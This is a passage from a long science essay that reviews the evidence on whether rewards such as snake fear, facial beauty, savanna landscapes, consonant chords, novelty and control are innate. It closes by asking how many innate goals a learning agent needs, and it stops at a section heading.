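From 1975 onwards, Arne Öhman and colleagues tested the idea by giving volunteers mild shocks with pictures of either snakes and spiders or flowers and mushrooms. After the shocks stopped, the snake and spider pictures made people's skin sweat for longer than the flower and mushroom pictures did. In *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, Öhman and Mineka (2001) explain such results by a "fear module", a brain system centred on the amygdala that responds automatically to ancient dangers and can hardly be influenced by conscious thought.

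The effect is probably real but small. Åhs and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 2018 and counted only 10 significant results in 27 tests. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, corrected the count to 11 of 26 and pointed out that small studies often miss a weak effect. The pattern of the significant results suggested that selective publication could not explain all of them. But when he left out the studies by Öhman's group, the estimated effect fell by about two thirds. Detecting an effect that small would take roughly 100 to 230 participants, and the typical study had 54. Del Giudice thinks the effect may be too weak to explain phobias.

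Learning to fear snakes may also have little to do with ancient dangers, and instead reflect that people learn well about whatever matters to them. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) cite an experiment with pictures of guns pointed at the viewer as evidence against a special status for snakes. Pictures of babies also stay linked to shocks for unusually long, although babies are not a threat.

### Monkeys watching frightened monkeys

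Monkeys that have never seen a snake provide better evidence than adult volunteers, who have heard about snakes all their lives. In 1980, Susan Mineka and colleagues compared 10 wild-reared rhesus monkeys with 10 laboratory-reared ones by placing food on the far side of a snake. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear, even of toy snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared monkeys showed only very mild responses, according to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*.

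The laboratory monkeys could learn this fear from other monkeys. In a 1984 experiment that *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* summarises, six monkeys that did not fear snakes watched their parents react to real and toy snakes. Five of the six became afraid of snakes.

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. To show the same fear directed at different objects, they filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then edited the videotapes to replace the snake with either a smaller toy snake or artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version over 12 sessions.

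Before the films, the monkeys reached over toy snakes or flowers for food about as quickly as they reached over wooden blocks. Afterwards, the monkeys that had seen the snake version hesitated much longer before reaching over toy snakes and showed more signs of fear, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Those that had seen the flower version still reached over flowers without hesitation.

In another experiment by the same researchers, monkeys learned at similar rates whether filmed snakes or filmed flowers signalled food, so the flowers were not just hard to learn about. A further 20 monkeys came to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. All of them saw both toys and the same frightened behaviour, and the only difference was which toy the fear was paired with. This rules out that watching a frightened monkey is enough to make monkeys nervous of crocodiles.

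Rolls lists flowers as a possible reward, which suggests another explanation for the flower result. If monkeys innately like flowers, they would be slower to learn to fear them. This explanation is less likely to apply to the toy rabbit, since nobody has proposed that monkeys find toy rabbits rewarding. But laboratory monkeys have lived safely with other monkeys, which are also furry, and that could slow their learning to fear the rabbit. A comparison with several harmless objects unlike anything in the monkeys' lives would settle this.

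On the whole, these experiments are good evidence for prepared learning and against the claim that snakes are an innate punisher for rhesus monkeys. Immaturity can't explain the monkeys' initial calm, because they were 4 to 11 years old. The sight of a frightened monkey is a better candidate for a primary punisher. Cook and Mineka noticed that observers sometimes retreated or looked away from the films, and they treat another monkey's fear as the event that trains the observer, as a shock would. But the observers had seen other monkeys before, so the experiments don't show whether their aversion to another monkey's fear was unlearned.

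A monkey can also learn that snakes are safe. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (2026) describes monkeys that first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes. They acquired little or no fear when they later saw a monkey behave fearfully around snakes.

Other species may differ from rhesus monkeys. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, a study of marmosets, cites several reports of captive-bred monkeys that feared real or fake snakes despite never having encountered a snake. Some of these reactions could be fear of any strange object, but the reports are a reason not to generalise from rhesus monkeys alone.

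Observations in the wild are ambiguous. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* reports that infant bonnet macaques let go of their mothers and approach snakes fearlessly, and their mothers grab them back. Older juveniles freeze or jump away. The article concludes that recognition of snakes is innate but latent until the right experience activates it. This is hard to distinguish from prepared learning, since the juveniles have had plenty of time to learn from their mothers' alarm. The article also reports that infant white-faced capuchins start giving alarm calls to snakes and other animals at about 11 months, whereas *Are Humans Prepared to Detect, Fear, and Avoid Snakes?* gives the age as one month. The difference matters because a one-month-old has had far less opportunity to learn.

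### Babies and snakes

Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue (2009) showed babies films of snakes and other animals. Babies aged 9 to 10 months did not react differently to the snakes. In a second experiment, babies aged 7 to 18 months looked longer at the snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one. This did not happen with still photographs.

The babies showed no spontaneous reaction to snakes, which is evidence against snakes being an innate punisher, at least at that age. They did match snakes with frightened voices, but this gives only limited support to prepared learning, because DeLoache and LoBue did not test whether the babies went on to fear snakes.

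In a later study, Thrasher and LoBue measured how strongly 6- to 9-month-olds blinked at a sudden noise while watching snakes or elephants. Fear usually makes people startle more, but the babies startled less while watching snakes. A university textbook, *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, presents this as evidence that babies are born able to learn to fear snakes rather than already afraid of them.

Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, measured 6-month-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal. They matched the pictures for colour, size and brightness. In 16 babies, pupils widened by an average of 0.14 millimetres at spiders and 0.03 at flowers. The same babies' pupils widened equally at snakes and fish. Hoehl and colleagues suspected that arousal at the snakes had carried over to the fish, so they showed snakes to one new group of 16 babies and fish to another. Pupils widened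 by an average of 0.29 millimetres at snakes and 0.17 at fish, and the difference only just reached significance.

Denzer (2018), in a commentary on *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, objects that the spiders were more complex pictures than the flowers, and that babies may find animals more exciting than plants. He also doubts the carry-over explanation, because carry-over should have raised the response to fish, which was much the same in both experiments. These criticisms are fair, and even if the results hold up, wide pupils are evidence that snakes draw attention or cause arousal, not that babies dislike them. Hoehl and colleagues mention a study in which 7-month-olds' pupils widened more at happy faces than at fearful ones. Denzer points to work in which 9-month-olds tried to grasp filmed snakes, and toddlers took a keen interest in a live snake in a cage.

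There is better evidence that babies detect snakes. In *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain*, researchers showed 7- to 10-month-olds six animal pictures a second, and every fifth picture was a snake. Scalp electrodes recorded a response at the same frequency as the snake pictures, so the babies' brains were distinguishing snakes from the other animals. This answers only the first of the four questions.

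Whatever is innate in people's response to snakes may not be specific to snakes. In *Revisiting the fear of snakes in children*, Souchet and Aubret (2016) asked 635 children to rate pictures as "nice" or "mean". The children called snakes mean only when the pictures contained triangular shapes, like a viper's head or the zigzag on its back, and triangles had the same effect on pictures of pets and smiley faces. Souchet and Aubret suggest that primates evolved an aversion to the shape of teeth and claws, which snakes then came to exploit. But children could also have learned from cartoon villains that pointed things are mean.

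### Attractive faces

Rolls lists beauty, "e.g., symmetry", as a reward and connects youthfulness with choosing a mate. Alan Slater and colleagues (1998) showed pairs of women's faces to newborns between 14 hours and about six days old. Adults had judged one face in each pair more attractive, and the babies looked longer at that face.

Newborns may not need a detector for beauty to look longer at attractive faces. Adults find a computer-made average of many faces more attractive than most of the faces that went into it. A baby that had seen a dozen faces could have formed a rough average and preferred faces close to it, which is why Slater and colleagues allowed for rapid learning after birth. Paul Quinn and colleagues (2008) found that 3- to 4-month-olds also look longer at cats' faces that adults find attractive, which would be odd if the preference were specifically for healthy human partners.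 It seems more like a general liking for certain patterns. As with newborns' preference for faces as such, looking is a weak measure of reward.

Adults will work to see attractive faces. In an experiment by Itzhak Aharon and colleagues (2001), heterosexual men pressed keys to keep pictures of beautiful women on a screen. They rated beautiful men as attractive too, but made no effort to keep looking at them. People can therefore judge a face attractive without finding it rewarding, which is a problem for the many studies that collect only ratings.

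### Why twins' tastes don't settle the question

People also disagree a lot about who is attractive. To find out why, Laura Germine and colleagues (2015) asked 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of non-identical twins to rate 200 faces. Identical twins' tastes were only a little more alike than non-identical twins', so genes explained about a fifth of the variation. Most of the rest came from experiences that twins in the same family do not share.

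This may seem to show that people learn what to find attractive, but heritability concerns only the differences between people, as in the case of opposable thumbs. Suppose a person's rating of a face is the sum of two parts:

*rating = the face's appeal to everyone + this person's own departure from the average*

Germine and colleagues estimated the heritability of individual departures from shared preferences. A liking for symmetry that everyone inherited equally would be one of the shared preferences, so it would not affect their estimate.

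Low heritability is compatible with a shared innate preference but is not evidence for one. People agree about faces roughly as much as they disagree, and the agreement could come from shared genes or from seeing the same films and advertisements.

### Waists and hips

Rolls's table also lists a low waist-to-hip ratio as a sexual reward. Devendra Singh (1993) showed American men line drawings of women and found that the men preferred a ratio of about 0.7. He argued that this shape indicates health and fertility, and that the preference might be universal.

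Douglas Yu and Glenn Shepard (1998) took Singh's drawings to a remote Matsigenka village in the Peruvian Amazon. The men there preferred heavier women and a waist-to-hip ratio of 0.9. Matsigenka men who had more contact with outsiders had tastes closer to those of Americans. Yu and Shepard suspected that many earlier "cross-cultural" tests had measured how far Western media had spread.

Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Adam Wetsman and Frank Marlowe (1999) found that men chose the heavier figures and paid little attention to waist-to-hip ratio. Singh's drawings show women only from the front. When Marlowe and colleagues (2005) used side views, Hadza men preferred more protruding buttocks than American men did. Protruding buttocks also lower a real woman's waist-to-hip ratio, so the two groups' preferences for actual bodies may be closer than the results from the frontal drawings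 suggested.

Such disagreement can refute the claim that men everywhere innately prefer a ratio of 0.7 as seen from the front, whatever their experience, because the Matsigenka would then prefer it too. But men could still inherit a preference that changes with experience or depends on conditions. Viren Swami and Martin Tovée (2006) found that hungry British students preferred heavier women than students who had just eaten did. Fatness could be a state-dependent reward, like salt, and more attractive wherever food is scarce.

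Johan Karremans and colleagues (2010) tested men who had been blind from birth and so had never seen an advertisement. The men felt two mannequins and preferred the one with the lower waist-to-hip ratio, though less strongly than sighted men did. This makes it unlikely that the preference comes only from pictures. It could still be learned, because the men had heard other people talk about women's bodies and had presumably touched some.

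### Savannas

Rolls lists "blue sky, cover, open space" as a reward that indicates safety. More cover usually means less open space, so the reward would have to be a combination of the two, such as a place where one can see far without being easily seen. The biologist Gordon Orians proposed that the savanna, grassland with scattered trees, has this combination, and that humans innately prefer it because our ancestors evolved there.

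John Balling and John Falk (1982) showed Americans photographs of savanna, desert and three kinds of forest, and asked how much they would like to live in or visit each place. None of the participants had been to a savanna. Eight-year-olds preferred savanna to all the other landscapes, but people aged 15 and over liked familiar kinds of forest just as much. Balling and Falk concluded that the innate preference shows most clearly in children, before experience adds other preferences.

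American eight-year-olds may prefer savanna because they have spent a lot of time in parks and gardens, which are also grass with scattered trees. Later studies have not consistently found a preference for savanna. Elizabeth Lyons (1983) found that people most liked the vegetation they knew best. In a study by Ke-Tsung Han (2007), Texan students rated six kinds of landscape. They preferred tundra and coniferous forest, and gave grassland low ratings.

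Falk and Balling (2010) replied with a study of people in the rainforest belt of Nigeria, who also preferred photographs of savanna, although many had never left the forest region. This is better evidence than the American study, because they had less opportunity to learn that savanna is pleasant. But they might have preferred it because it looked easier to farm or walk through, which is a judgment about consequences. Participants in these studies also didn't have to do anything to see a landscape, so the third of the four questions remains unanswered.

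The same caution applies to fear of snakes. *Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* reports about 125,000 deaths a year from snakebite worldwide, but a negligible number in Central Europe. *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?*, which compares Somalis with Czechs, treats Europeans' fear of vipers as inherited from ancestors who lived in Africa. Because the consequences of vipers differ so much between the two regions, agreement between Somalis and Czechs is stronger evidence of an innate fear than cross-cultural agreement usually is. It still can't prove that the fear is unlearned, because Czech children can learn it from stories and frightened adults, even though they are unlikely to learn it from snakes themselves.

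### Consonant chords

Rolls includes soothing vocalisations among the rewards and suggests that they are part of the evolutionary history of music. Some psychologists go further and propose that people innately prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones. Notes sound consonant to Western listeners when their frequencies form simple ratios, such as 3 to 2.

Josh McDermott and colleagues (2016) tested the preference for consonant chords with the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon and whose music has no harmony. The Tsimane' rated dissonant chords as pleasant as consonant ones. Americans clearly preferred the consonant chords, and Bolivians in a nearby town had a weaker preference in the same direction. The Tsimane' understood the task and could hear the differences. They discriminated between sounds much as Americans did, and like Americans they preferred laughter to gasps and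 disliked the rough, buzzing quality of two tones very close in pitch.

This refutes the idea that every normal adult finds consonance pleasant whatever music they grow up with. Babies could still start with the preference and lose it if they don't hear harmony. Nobuo Masataka (2006) found that two-day-olds, including hearing babies of deaf parents, looked longer while listening to a consonant minuet than to a dissonant version. But Judy Plantinga and Sandra Trehub (2014) found no such preference in 6-month-olds, who instead preferred whichever kind of music they had just heard for a few minutes. Learning through familiarity seems the simpler explanation for the adults' responses.

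The sounds that both the Tsimane' and Americans like or dislike are not necessarily innate rewards or punishers either. Laughter accompanies play and friendly company in every society, so anyone could learn to like it. The dislike of roughness is a better candidate, because it is less obvious what people would have learned to associate with a buzzing tone. But screams are also rough, and children everywhere hear them, so people could have learned this dislike too.

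## Novelty and control over events

Rolls lists novel stimuli as rewards, on the grounds that they encourage animals to investigate everything their environment might offer. Whether a stimulus is novel depends on what the animal has sensed before, so the same snake can be new to one monkey and familiar to another. Genes therefore can't make novelty rewarding by building a detector for a particular feature, as they do for sweetness. They would have to specify a comparison between what the animal senses now and what it remembers, and attach value to the result.

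Rats do make such comparisons. The psychologist Robert Butler describes an experiment in his review *Stimulation Drives*. A glass door kept each rat in the stem of a T-shaped maze for several seconds, where it could see one white arm and one black arm. The experimenters then took the rat out and replaced one arm, so that both were white or both were black. When they put the rat back, it nearly always entered the changed arm. The two arms now looked alike, and the rat had just seen both colours, so only its memory of the earlier layout could have guided it.

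Novelty may be easier for genes to make rewarding than a learned idea such as status. Turner argued that genes can't find the neurons that will come to represent such an idea. But a signal that something fails to match memory doesn't represent any particular thing, so the brain could produce it in the same place whatever the animal has learned.

### Novelty, surprise, information and control

"Curiosity" can mean wanting any of four things, which often occur together:

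- **Novelty:** the animal has not met the stimulus before.
- **Surprise:** the event was unlikely, given what came before it. Meeting your dentist on a mountain is surprising, but your dentist is not novel.
- **Information:** the event reduces the animal's uncertainty about something. A weather forecast can do this in words you have heard a hundred times.
- **Control:** the event depends on what the animal does. A light switch still gives you control after ten years in the same house.

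The standard measure of an event's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the event had. A coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 64 has a surprise of 6 bits. The rats in the maze seem to have been drawn to surprise rather than novelty, since they had already seen both colours.

### Working for something to look at

In 1953 Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a box and let them open a door if they chose the right colour, yellow or blue. The monkeys learned which colour to choose, though their only reward was a view of what was going on outside. Choosing a colour is an arbitrary action, so the view was evidently a goal.

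Stimulation of other senses can also be reinforcing. Butler's review describes monkeys in a soundproofed room with two levers, one of which turned on 12 seconds of sound from the monkey colony. They preferred that lever, and they changed levers when the experimenters swapped the levers' functions. Rats learned to tell a bright cue from a dim one when the reward was a minute in a maze that contained no food.

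What made the view rewarding is less clear. Butler's monkeys were always interested in other monkeys, so some of the reward may have been company. But mice, rats and monkeys in a dark cage will also press a lever for a brief flash of light, which provides no company and soon stops being new. Butler therefore preferred to speak of a drive for stimulation, and for changes in stimulation, rather than curiosity. Monkeys pressed more for light the longer they had been in the dark, up to eight hours, and animals pressed less when the box was already bright. On this evidence, stimulation is a state-dependent reward, like salt, that animals want more when they have had too little of it. But animals respond to more than change. Monkeys offered two copies of a film looked at each about equally often, but watched for longer if the picture was in focus, in colour and the right way up.

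Monkeys seem less interested in information than people are. Yale Daily News reports an experiment with a box that lit up and made a sound when certain objects were placed on it. The monkeys made no attempt to learn which objects worked unless they might get food immediately. Brian Edwards, who led the study, contrasted this with people's interest in "learning for learning's sake". Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka (2009) found that monkeys chose to see a symbol that told them whether a large or small drink was coming, although knowing this could not change the drink. The two results suggest that monkeys want to know what reward they will get and care much less about how a box works.

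### Babies who control pictures and mobiles

Einar Siqueland and Clement DeLucia (1969) let babies bring up pictures by sucking hard on a dummy. The babies sucked more when this worked, and less as the pictures grew familiar. Milewski and Siqueland (1975), in *Discrimination of color and pattern novelty in one-month human infants*, found that one-month-olds' sucking recovered when a new colour or pattern appeared, which suggests that the decline wasn't simply tiredness. In *Infants in Control*, Wang, Bolhuis and colleagues (2012) found that 6- and 8-month-olds learned to make new pictures appear by moving their eyes, and anticipated the result after as few as three trials.

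The best-known task of this kind began in a psychologist's home. Carolyn Rovee-Collier needed to keep her six-week-old son quiet while she studied for her exams, so she tied the silk belt of her dress to his foot and to the mobile above him. He kicked more when the belt was attached. *Making the World Behave* (2021), a review of the research that followed, describes the usual procedure:

1. For three minutes, a ribbon joins the baby's ankle to an empty stand, and the experimenter counts kicks.
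2. For nine minutes, the ribbon is attached to the mobile. The harder and faster the baby kicks, the more the mobile moves.
3. For three more minutes, the ribbon goes back to the empty stand.

Babies of two or three months double or triple their kicking within a few minutes when a ribbon ties one leg to a mobile. They move the attached leg more than their other limbs, and when experimenters move the ribbon to the other leg, they begin kicking with that one instead. The mobile therefore reinforces the particular movement that works. Jean Piaget, who had watched his own son do something similar, took the movements for expressions of joy, but joy should make a baby wave all its limbs. The effect is less reliable in laboratories than in babies' homes, according to *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021).

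John Watson and Craig Ramey (1972) gave two-month-olds a mobile at home for ten minutes a day over two weeks. Some babies could turn it by pressing their heads on a pillow that contained a switch. These babies began to press more often, and smiled and cooed at the mobile. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* notes that babies did not react this way when the mobile moved regardless of what they did.

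### Is it the control or the movement?

A baby who kicks to move a mobile both controls it and sees it move. *Making the World Behave* reports that Rovee-Collier thought control strengthened the kicking, as did the sights and sensations the kicking produced. The smiles in Watson and Ramey's study support her view, because the babies who could only watch also saw the mobile turn. But smiling is not a measure of reinforcement. *Choice Responding in Infants and Preschoolers*, a 1987 thesis, objects that the belief that babies enjoy control rests largely on anecdotes about babies smiling when they have it and fussing when they lose it.

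Comparing babies who control a stimulus with babies who get it whatever they do also fails to show whether control itself is reinforcing. Williams and Corbetta (2016), in *Assessing the Impact of Movement Consequences on the Development of Early Reaching*, gave some three-month-olds a toy that moved and made sounds only when they touched it, and others a toy that did so all the time. The babies with the responsive toy made more progress in reaching. We would expect this if they valued control, but also if they valued only the movement and sound, which the other babies got without reaching.

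A cleaner test is to see whether an animal rejects a reward it did not choose. J. Lee Kavanau (1967) gave captive white-footed mice a motor-driven running wheel that they could switch on and off. They often switched it on and ran, but when Kavanau switched it on, they switched it off. The wheel was the same in both cases, so the mice seem to have valued deciding when it turned. But they may just have disliked being made to run at that moment.

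Watson made the more radical proposal that babies first smile at people because people respond to them, as the mobile did. *Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy* describes a case that fits this idea. A severely delayed eight-month-old learned to turn a mobile by kicking a pillow, and at the same time began to smile at both the mobile and her mother for the first time. If Watson was right, a face may be rewarding partly because it responds to the baby, in addition to any value it gains from food and touch. However, one child is weak evidence, and she might have begun to smile around then anyway.

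### Brain circuits for seeking novelty

Two laboratories have traced an interest in new things to the zona incerta, a thin layer of cells deep in the brain. *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues, 2021) examined inhibitory neurons in the middle part of this layer in mice. These neurons receive signals from the prefrontal cortex and inhibit the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain. Neuroscience News' *Brain Mechanism of Curiosity Unraveled* reports that when the researchers silenced the neurons, mice investigated things more briefly and less thoroughly. When they activated the neurons, mice spent more time with other mice and new objects, compared with familiar objects and food. *Seeking motivation and reward* adds that changing activity in the pathway affected only deep investigation, not more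 casual inspection.

Sniffing and handling an object are natural responses to it, so these results do not show that the mice would have worked to get one. Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2022) came closer with monkeys in *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*. They gave the monkeys a familiar pattern to look at. Looking at either of two patterns made a picture appear that the monkey had never seen, while looking at either of two others brought up another familiar picture. The monkey got the same juice at the same time whatever it did. All four monkeys moved their eyes faster to the patterns that led to new pictures, and three monkeys tested with a choice between the two kinds preferred those patterns.

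The researchers then injected a drug to silence the zona incerta on one side of the brain, in 11 sessions with two monkeys. The monkeys became less biased towards novelty when the pattern was on the side of the screen opposite the injection, but not when it was on the same side. A general loss of interest in the task should have affected both sides. Signals about novelty appeared earlier than in the zona incerta in a part of the temporal cortex that helps the brain remember objects, where the comparison with memory might take place.

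The eye movements are still not quite arbitrary, because the new picture appeared where the monkey was looking. A Pavlovian tendency to look where something new is about to appear could produce the same result. Requiring the monkeys to look left to make a new picture appear on the right would help to rule this out.

Ogasawara and colleagues found that in monkeys, only 1 of 32 dopamine neurons was more active when a new picture was present or expected, compared with 22 of 103 neurons in the zona incerta. By contrast, *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection* found that in people, cues predicting new images activated the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. Brain scans measure blood flow to a whole region, so other cells there may have been responsible. If monkeys work to see new pictures, those pictures are rewards whether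 or not dopamine neurons respond.

The zona incerta is probably not a dedicated novelty centre. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* found that its inhibitory neurons signal movement in general, and Korobkova and Dias (2026), in *Demonstrating the ability of GABAergic cells in the zona incerta*, found that these neurons affect how much effort mice will make. Mocellin, Barnstedt and Luxem (2024), in *A septal-ventral tegmental area circuit drives exploratory behavior*, describe a separate pathway that also promotes exploration by making mice approach new objects more.

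### When animals prefer the familiar

Animals often avoid new things, so novelty is not simply a reward. S. A. Barnett showed in the 1950s that wild rats stay away from a new object near their usual food, even if they go hungry for a while, whereas tame laboratory rats soon investigate it. The two kinds of rat belong to the same species, so breeding in captivity may have changed the balance between fear and interest. Butler reports that rats at first prefer new foods, but in many other experiments they take only a little of a new flavour until they have learned that it is harmless.

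Fear and interest can also alternate in the same animal. Infant chimpanzees at first retreat to the back of the cage from a strange object, but they explore more as they meet more new objects. Harlow's monkeys explored a room of unfamiliar things only when the cloth mother was there. *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species* (Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2022), a review by members of both zona incerta teams, describes mammals as seeking or avoiding new objects depending on the context, even before they have learned what the objects are worth.

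Babies sometimes prefer the familiar without any sign of fear, as newborns do when they choose a story they heard in the womb. Michael Hunter and Elinor Ames (1988) proposed that the preference depends on how much of the stimulus a baby has processed. They suggested that a baby who has begun to take in a picture prefers it until they have finished, then prefers a new one. Younger babies take longer to process a picture, and all babies take longer with complicated ones, so the change comes later in both cases. This could reconcile many conflicting results, but unless researchers can predict when a baby will have finished, the theory is consistent with either preference.

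Celeste Kidd and colleagues (2012) made more exact predictions. They showed 7- and 8-month-olds animations of objects appearing from boxes, and used the earlier events to calculate how surprising each new one was. The babies were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. Rolls's table similarly lists danger and excitement as rewards "if not too extreme". But Kidd and colleagues measured looking, which may show attention rather than reward, as with threatening faces.

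### Could one rule cover all this?

Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (2007) suggested that what rewards an animal is learning progress, meaning a fall in the errors it makes when predicting what will happen:

*reward = earlier error − present error*

Suppose a baby watches a toy pop out of one of two boxes. If the toy always comes out of the left box, the baby soon makes no errors and has no further progress to make. If the box is random, the baby guesses wrong half the time however long it watches, so it makes no progress. But if the toy follows a pattern that the baby can just about work out, errors might fall from 50% to 20%, and watching is rewarding while they fall.

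This would explain why babies who can suck to see a picture stop once they know it, why they stay with one they are still working out, and why they look away from events that are too simple or too hard to predict. Genes would also need to specify only one quantity, instead of a list of interesting things.

The learning-progress rule does not explain why wild rats avoid new objects, which presumably requires a separate fear of the unknown, or why a monkey will press a lever again and again for the same flash of light. It also doesn't explain the appeal of control well, because Watson and Ramey's babies smiled once they had learned to work the mobile, when there was little left to learn. Learning progress may therefore be one primary reward, but Butler's stimulation and Rovee-Collier's control would probably need separate entries.

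### Play

Rolls lists play as a reward without giving a reason. A. P. Humphreys and Dorothy Einon (1981) found that young rats will learn a maze for a chance to play with another rat, so play can reinforce a fairly arbitrary action. Rats also play more after a period alone, as if they had missed it. But a play-fight includes touch, warmth, surprises and a partner who responds, each of which may be rewarding separately. Play with objects is also hard to distinguish from the exploration described above. Play might therefore be several rewards that occur together. To show that play is itself a reward, an experimenter would have to find that rats work harder for a playful partner than for an equally warm and unfamiliar one that won't play.

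### Is the value of exploring learned?

In *Newborn Habituation to Visual Stimuli* (1974), 36 newborns looked less at a checkerboard the more they saw it. Babies also respond to new things by looking or sucking, and Butler's monkeys learned an arbitrary rule to get a view. These findings leave open whether novelty is reinforcing without prior learning. Under a drive theory such as Hull's, exploring would be a secondary reinforcer, because animals that explore sometimes find food, warmth or safety.

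Exploring becomes rewarding very early, which suggests that its appeal isn't learned from being paired with food. Infant rhesus monkeys handle objects within days of birth, and by two or three months they learn to solve simple problems for the chance to handle something. But they have already had a lot of milk by then and may have learned to associate handling things with feeding, so age alone doesn't rule out learning.

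Stronger evidence is that exploration does not extinguish. Monkeys will hold open a spring-loaded door to look out for several hours a day, day after day, and they will work at small mechanical devices throughout a ten-hour session. A secondary reinforcer should have lost its effect by then. Caged monkeys are fed whether or not they explore, which counts against the idea that they keep exploring because it is rewarded at other times.

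Infants' experience also counts against the theory. A baby's milk, warmth and comfort come from the same few people in the same few places. If babies valued things only because of what usually came with them, they should learn to prefer familiar things and have little reason to want anything new. Association can explain a baby's preference for its mother much better than its loss of interest in a picture it has seen many times.

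Butler describes animals that pressed a lever for light at extremely high rates after experimenters had kept them in darkness or near-darkness for their first months. Animals with no experience of seeing can't have learned that sights lead to food, so this result also suggests that light, or a change in stimulation, has unlearned value. However, animals reared so abnormally might press any lever a great deal.

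Novelty is therefore probably a primary reward, at least when an animal feels safe, though "changing stimulation" or "learning progress" might be a more accurate entry in Rolls's table. It is less certain that control is a primary reward. A two-month-old has cried hundreds of times, and an adult has usually come with milk or a cuddle, so the baby has had many chances to learn that getting a response is good.

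Susan Mineka and colleagues (1986) reared some infant monkeys in cages where pressing levers or pulling chains brought food, water and treats. Other monkeys received the same things at the same times, whatever they did. The monkeys with control were later less afraid of a mechanical toy and explored a new playroom more, so control matters for development. The monkeys without control would be close to ideal for testing whether the value of control is learned. An experimenter could let them choose between two lights, one that flashes when they touch a panel and one that flashes just as often by itself. These monkeys would have had much less opportunity than a human baby to learn that control brings anything good, so a preference for the first light would be hard to explain by learning.

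## How many innate goals a flexible agent needs

Novelty, stimulation, learning progress and control could be four innate rewards, or four descriptions of one or two. Any total count of innate rewards is uncertain for the same reason. In 2025 Rolls repeated his estimate that there may be "in the order of 100" primary reinforcers, "each specified by different genes". He does not explain in that work how he reached the number, and his table gives fewer than fifty examples.

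The estimate is about humans and other animals, but it also raises the design question of how many innate goals an agent needs if it can learn the rest. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, including a computer program.

### When are two reinforcers different?

Counting receptors would not give the number of innate goals, because receptors do not match goals one to one. Humans have 25 working bitter receptors, but Rolls sensibly lists bitterness once, because all of them lead to the same rejection. He lists sweet and umami separately, although their receptors share a protein, T1R3. Novelty has no receptor, so a receptor count would leave it out.

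We could instead count the rewards that lose value independently of one another. Rolls (2014), in *Emotion and decision-making explained*, describes sensory-specific satiety, in which a reward loses value after someone has been receiving it for several minutes, while other rewards keep more of theirs. Someone who has had enough chicken may still want a banana. But this test splits rewards too finely. Barbara Rolls, Edmund Rolls and colleagues (1982) gave people Smarties, chocolates that differ only in the colour of their shells. After people had eaten one colour, their liking for its taste fell more than their liking for the other colours. The test would therefore count eating each colour as a separate goal specified by genes, which is implausible.

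Gene knockouts are also an unreliable way to count innate rewards. Disabling TRPM5 in mice removes sweet, umami and bitter tastes together, so counting by gene would combine two rewards and a punisher into one. Voles without the oxytocin receptor still form pair bonds, so knocking out the best-known gene for that reward would not identify it.

A better rule is to count two reinforcers separately if the unlearned value of one can change while the other's stays the same. By this rule, sugar provides two rewards, because mice can stop finding its taste rewarding while still finding its effects in the gut rewarding, or the reverse. Red and green Smarties are not separate innate rewards, because people presumably learned to like the look of both. Researchers can't yet apply the rule to most of the social entries in Rolls's table, because nobody has isolated their unlearned value.

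*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) uses "goal" for a specific end state that someone is working towards, such as a finished sandwich. Hunger can lead a person to choose that goal, but the person can also ignore the hunger. People have countless such goals, and almost none are innate, so Rolls's figure makes sense only as a count of the unlearned sources of value that can lead people to choose them.

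### The case for many goals

The simplest argument for many innate goals is that one thing rarely meets two needs. Water does not replace salt, and neither keeps an animal warm. An animal that valued only food could in principle learn that drinking lets it go on eating, but it might die of thirst before learning this.

Some consequences come too late for an animal to learn from them. Mating produces young weeks or months later, and no animal could work out by trial and error that it leads to grandchildren. Other consequences, such as a first snakebite, can kill the animal before it learns anything.

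Rolls adds that the rewards must be comparable in strength. If food were always much more rewarding than anything else, an animal would never drink or reproduce. He therefore thinks that genes set the values of rewards on a common scale, so that the animal pursues each one often enough. But he denies that the brain converts rewards into a common currency, since an amount of value alone would not tell the animal which reward to pursue.

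This shows that the brain must keep track of what each reward is, but it can also calculate a common value for different rewards. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. Some neurons fired according to the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was, and others according to which juice the monkey had chosen.

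An animal with many goals also has to decide when to switch between them. In Rolls's account, satiety leads the animal to leave a reward it has had for a while, and incentive motivation has the opposite effect, making a reward more attractive just after the animal has started on it. Without some such effect, an animal that is equally hungry and thirsty might walk back and forth between food and water, taking one mouthful at a time.

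### The case for few

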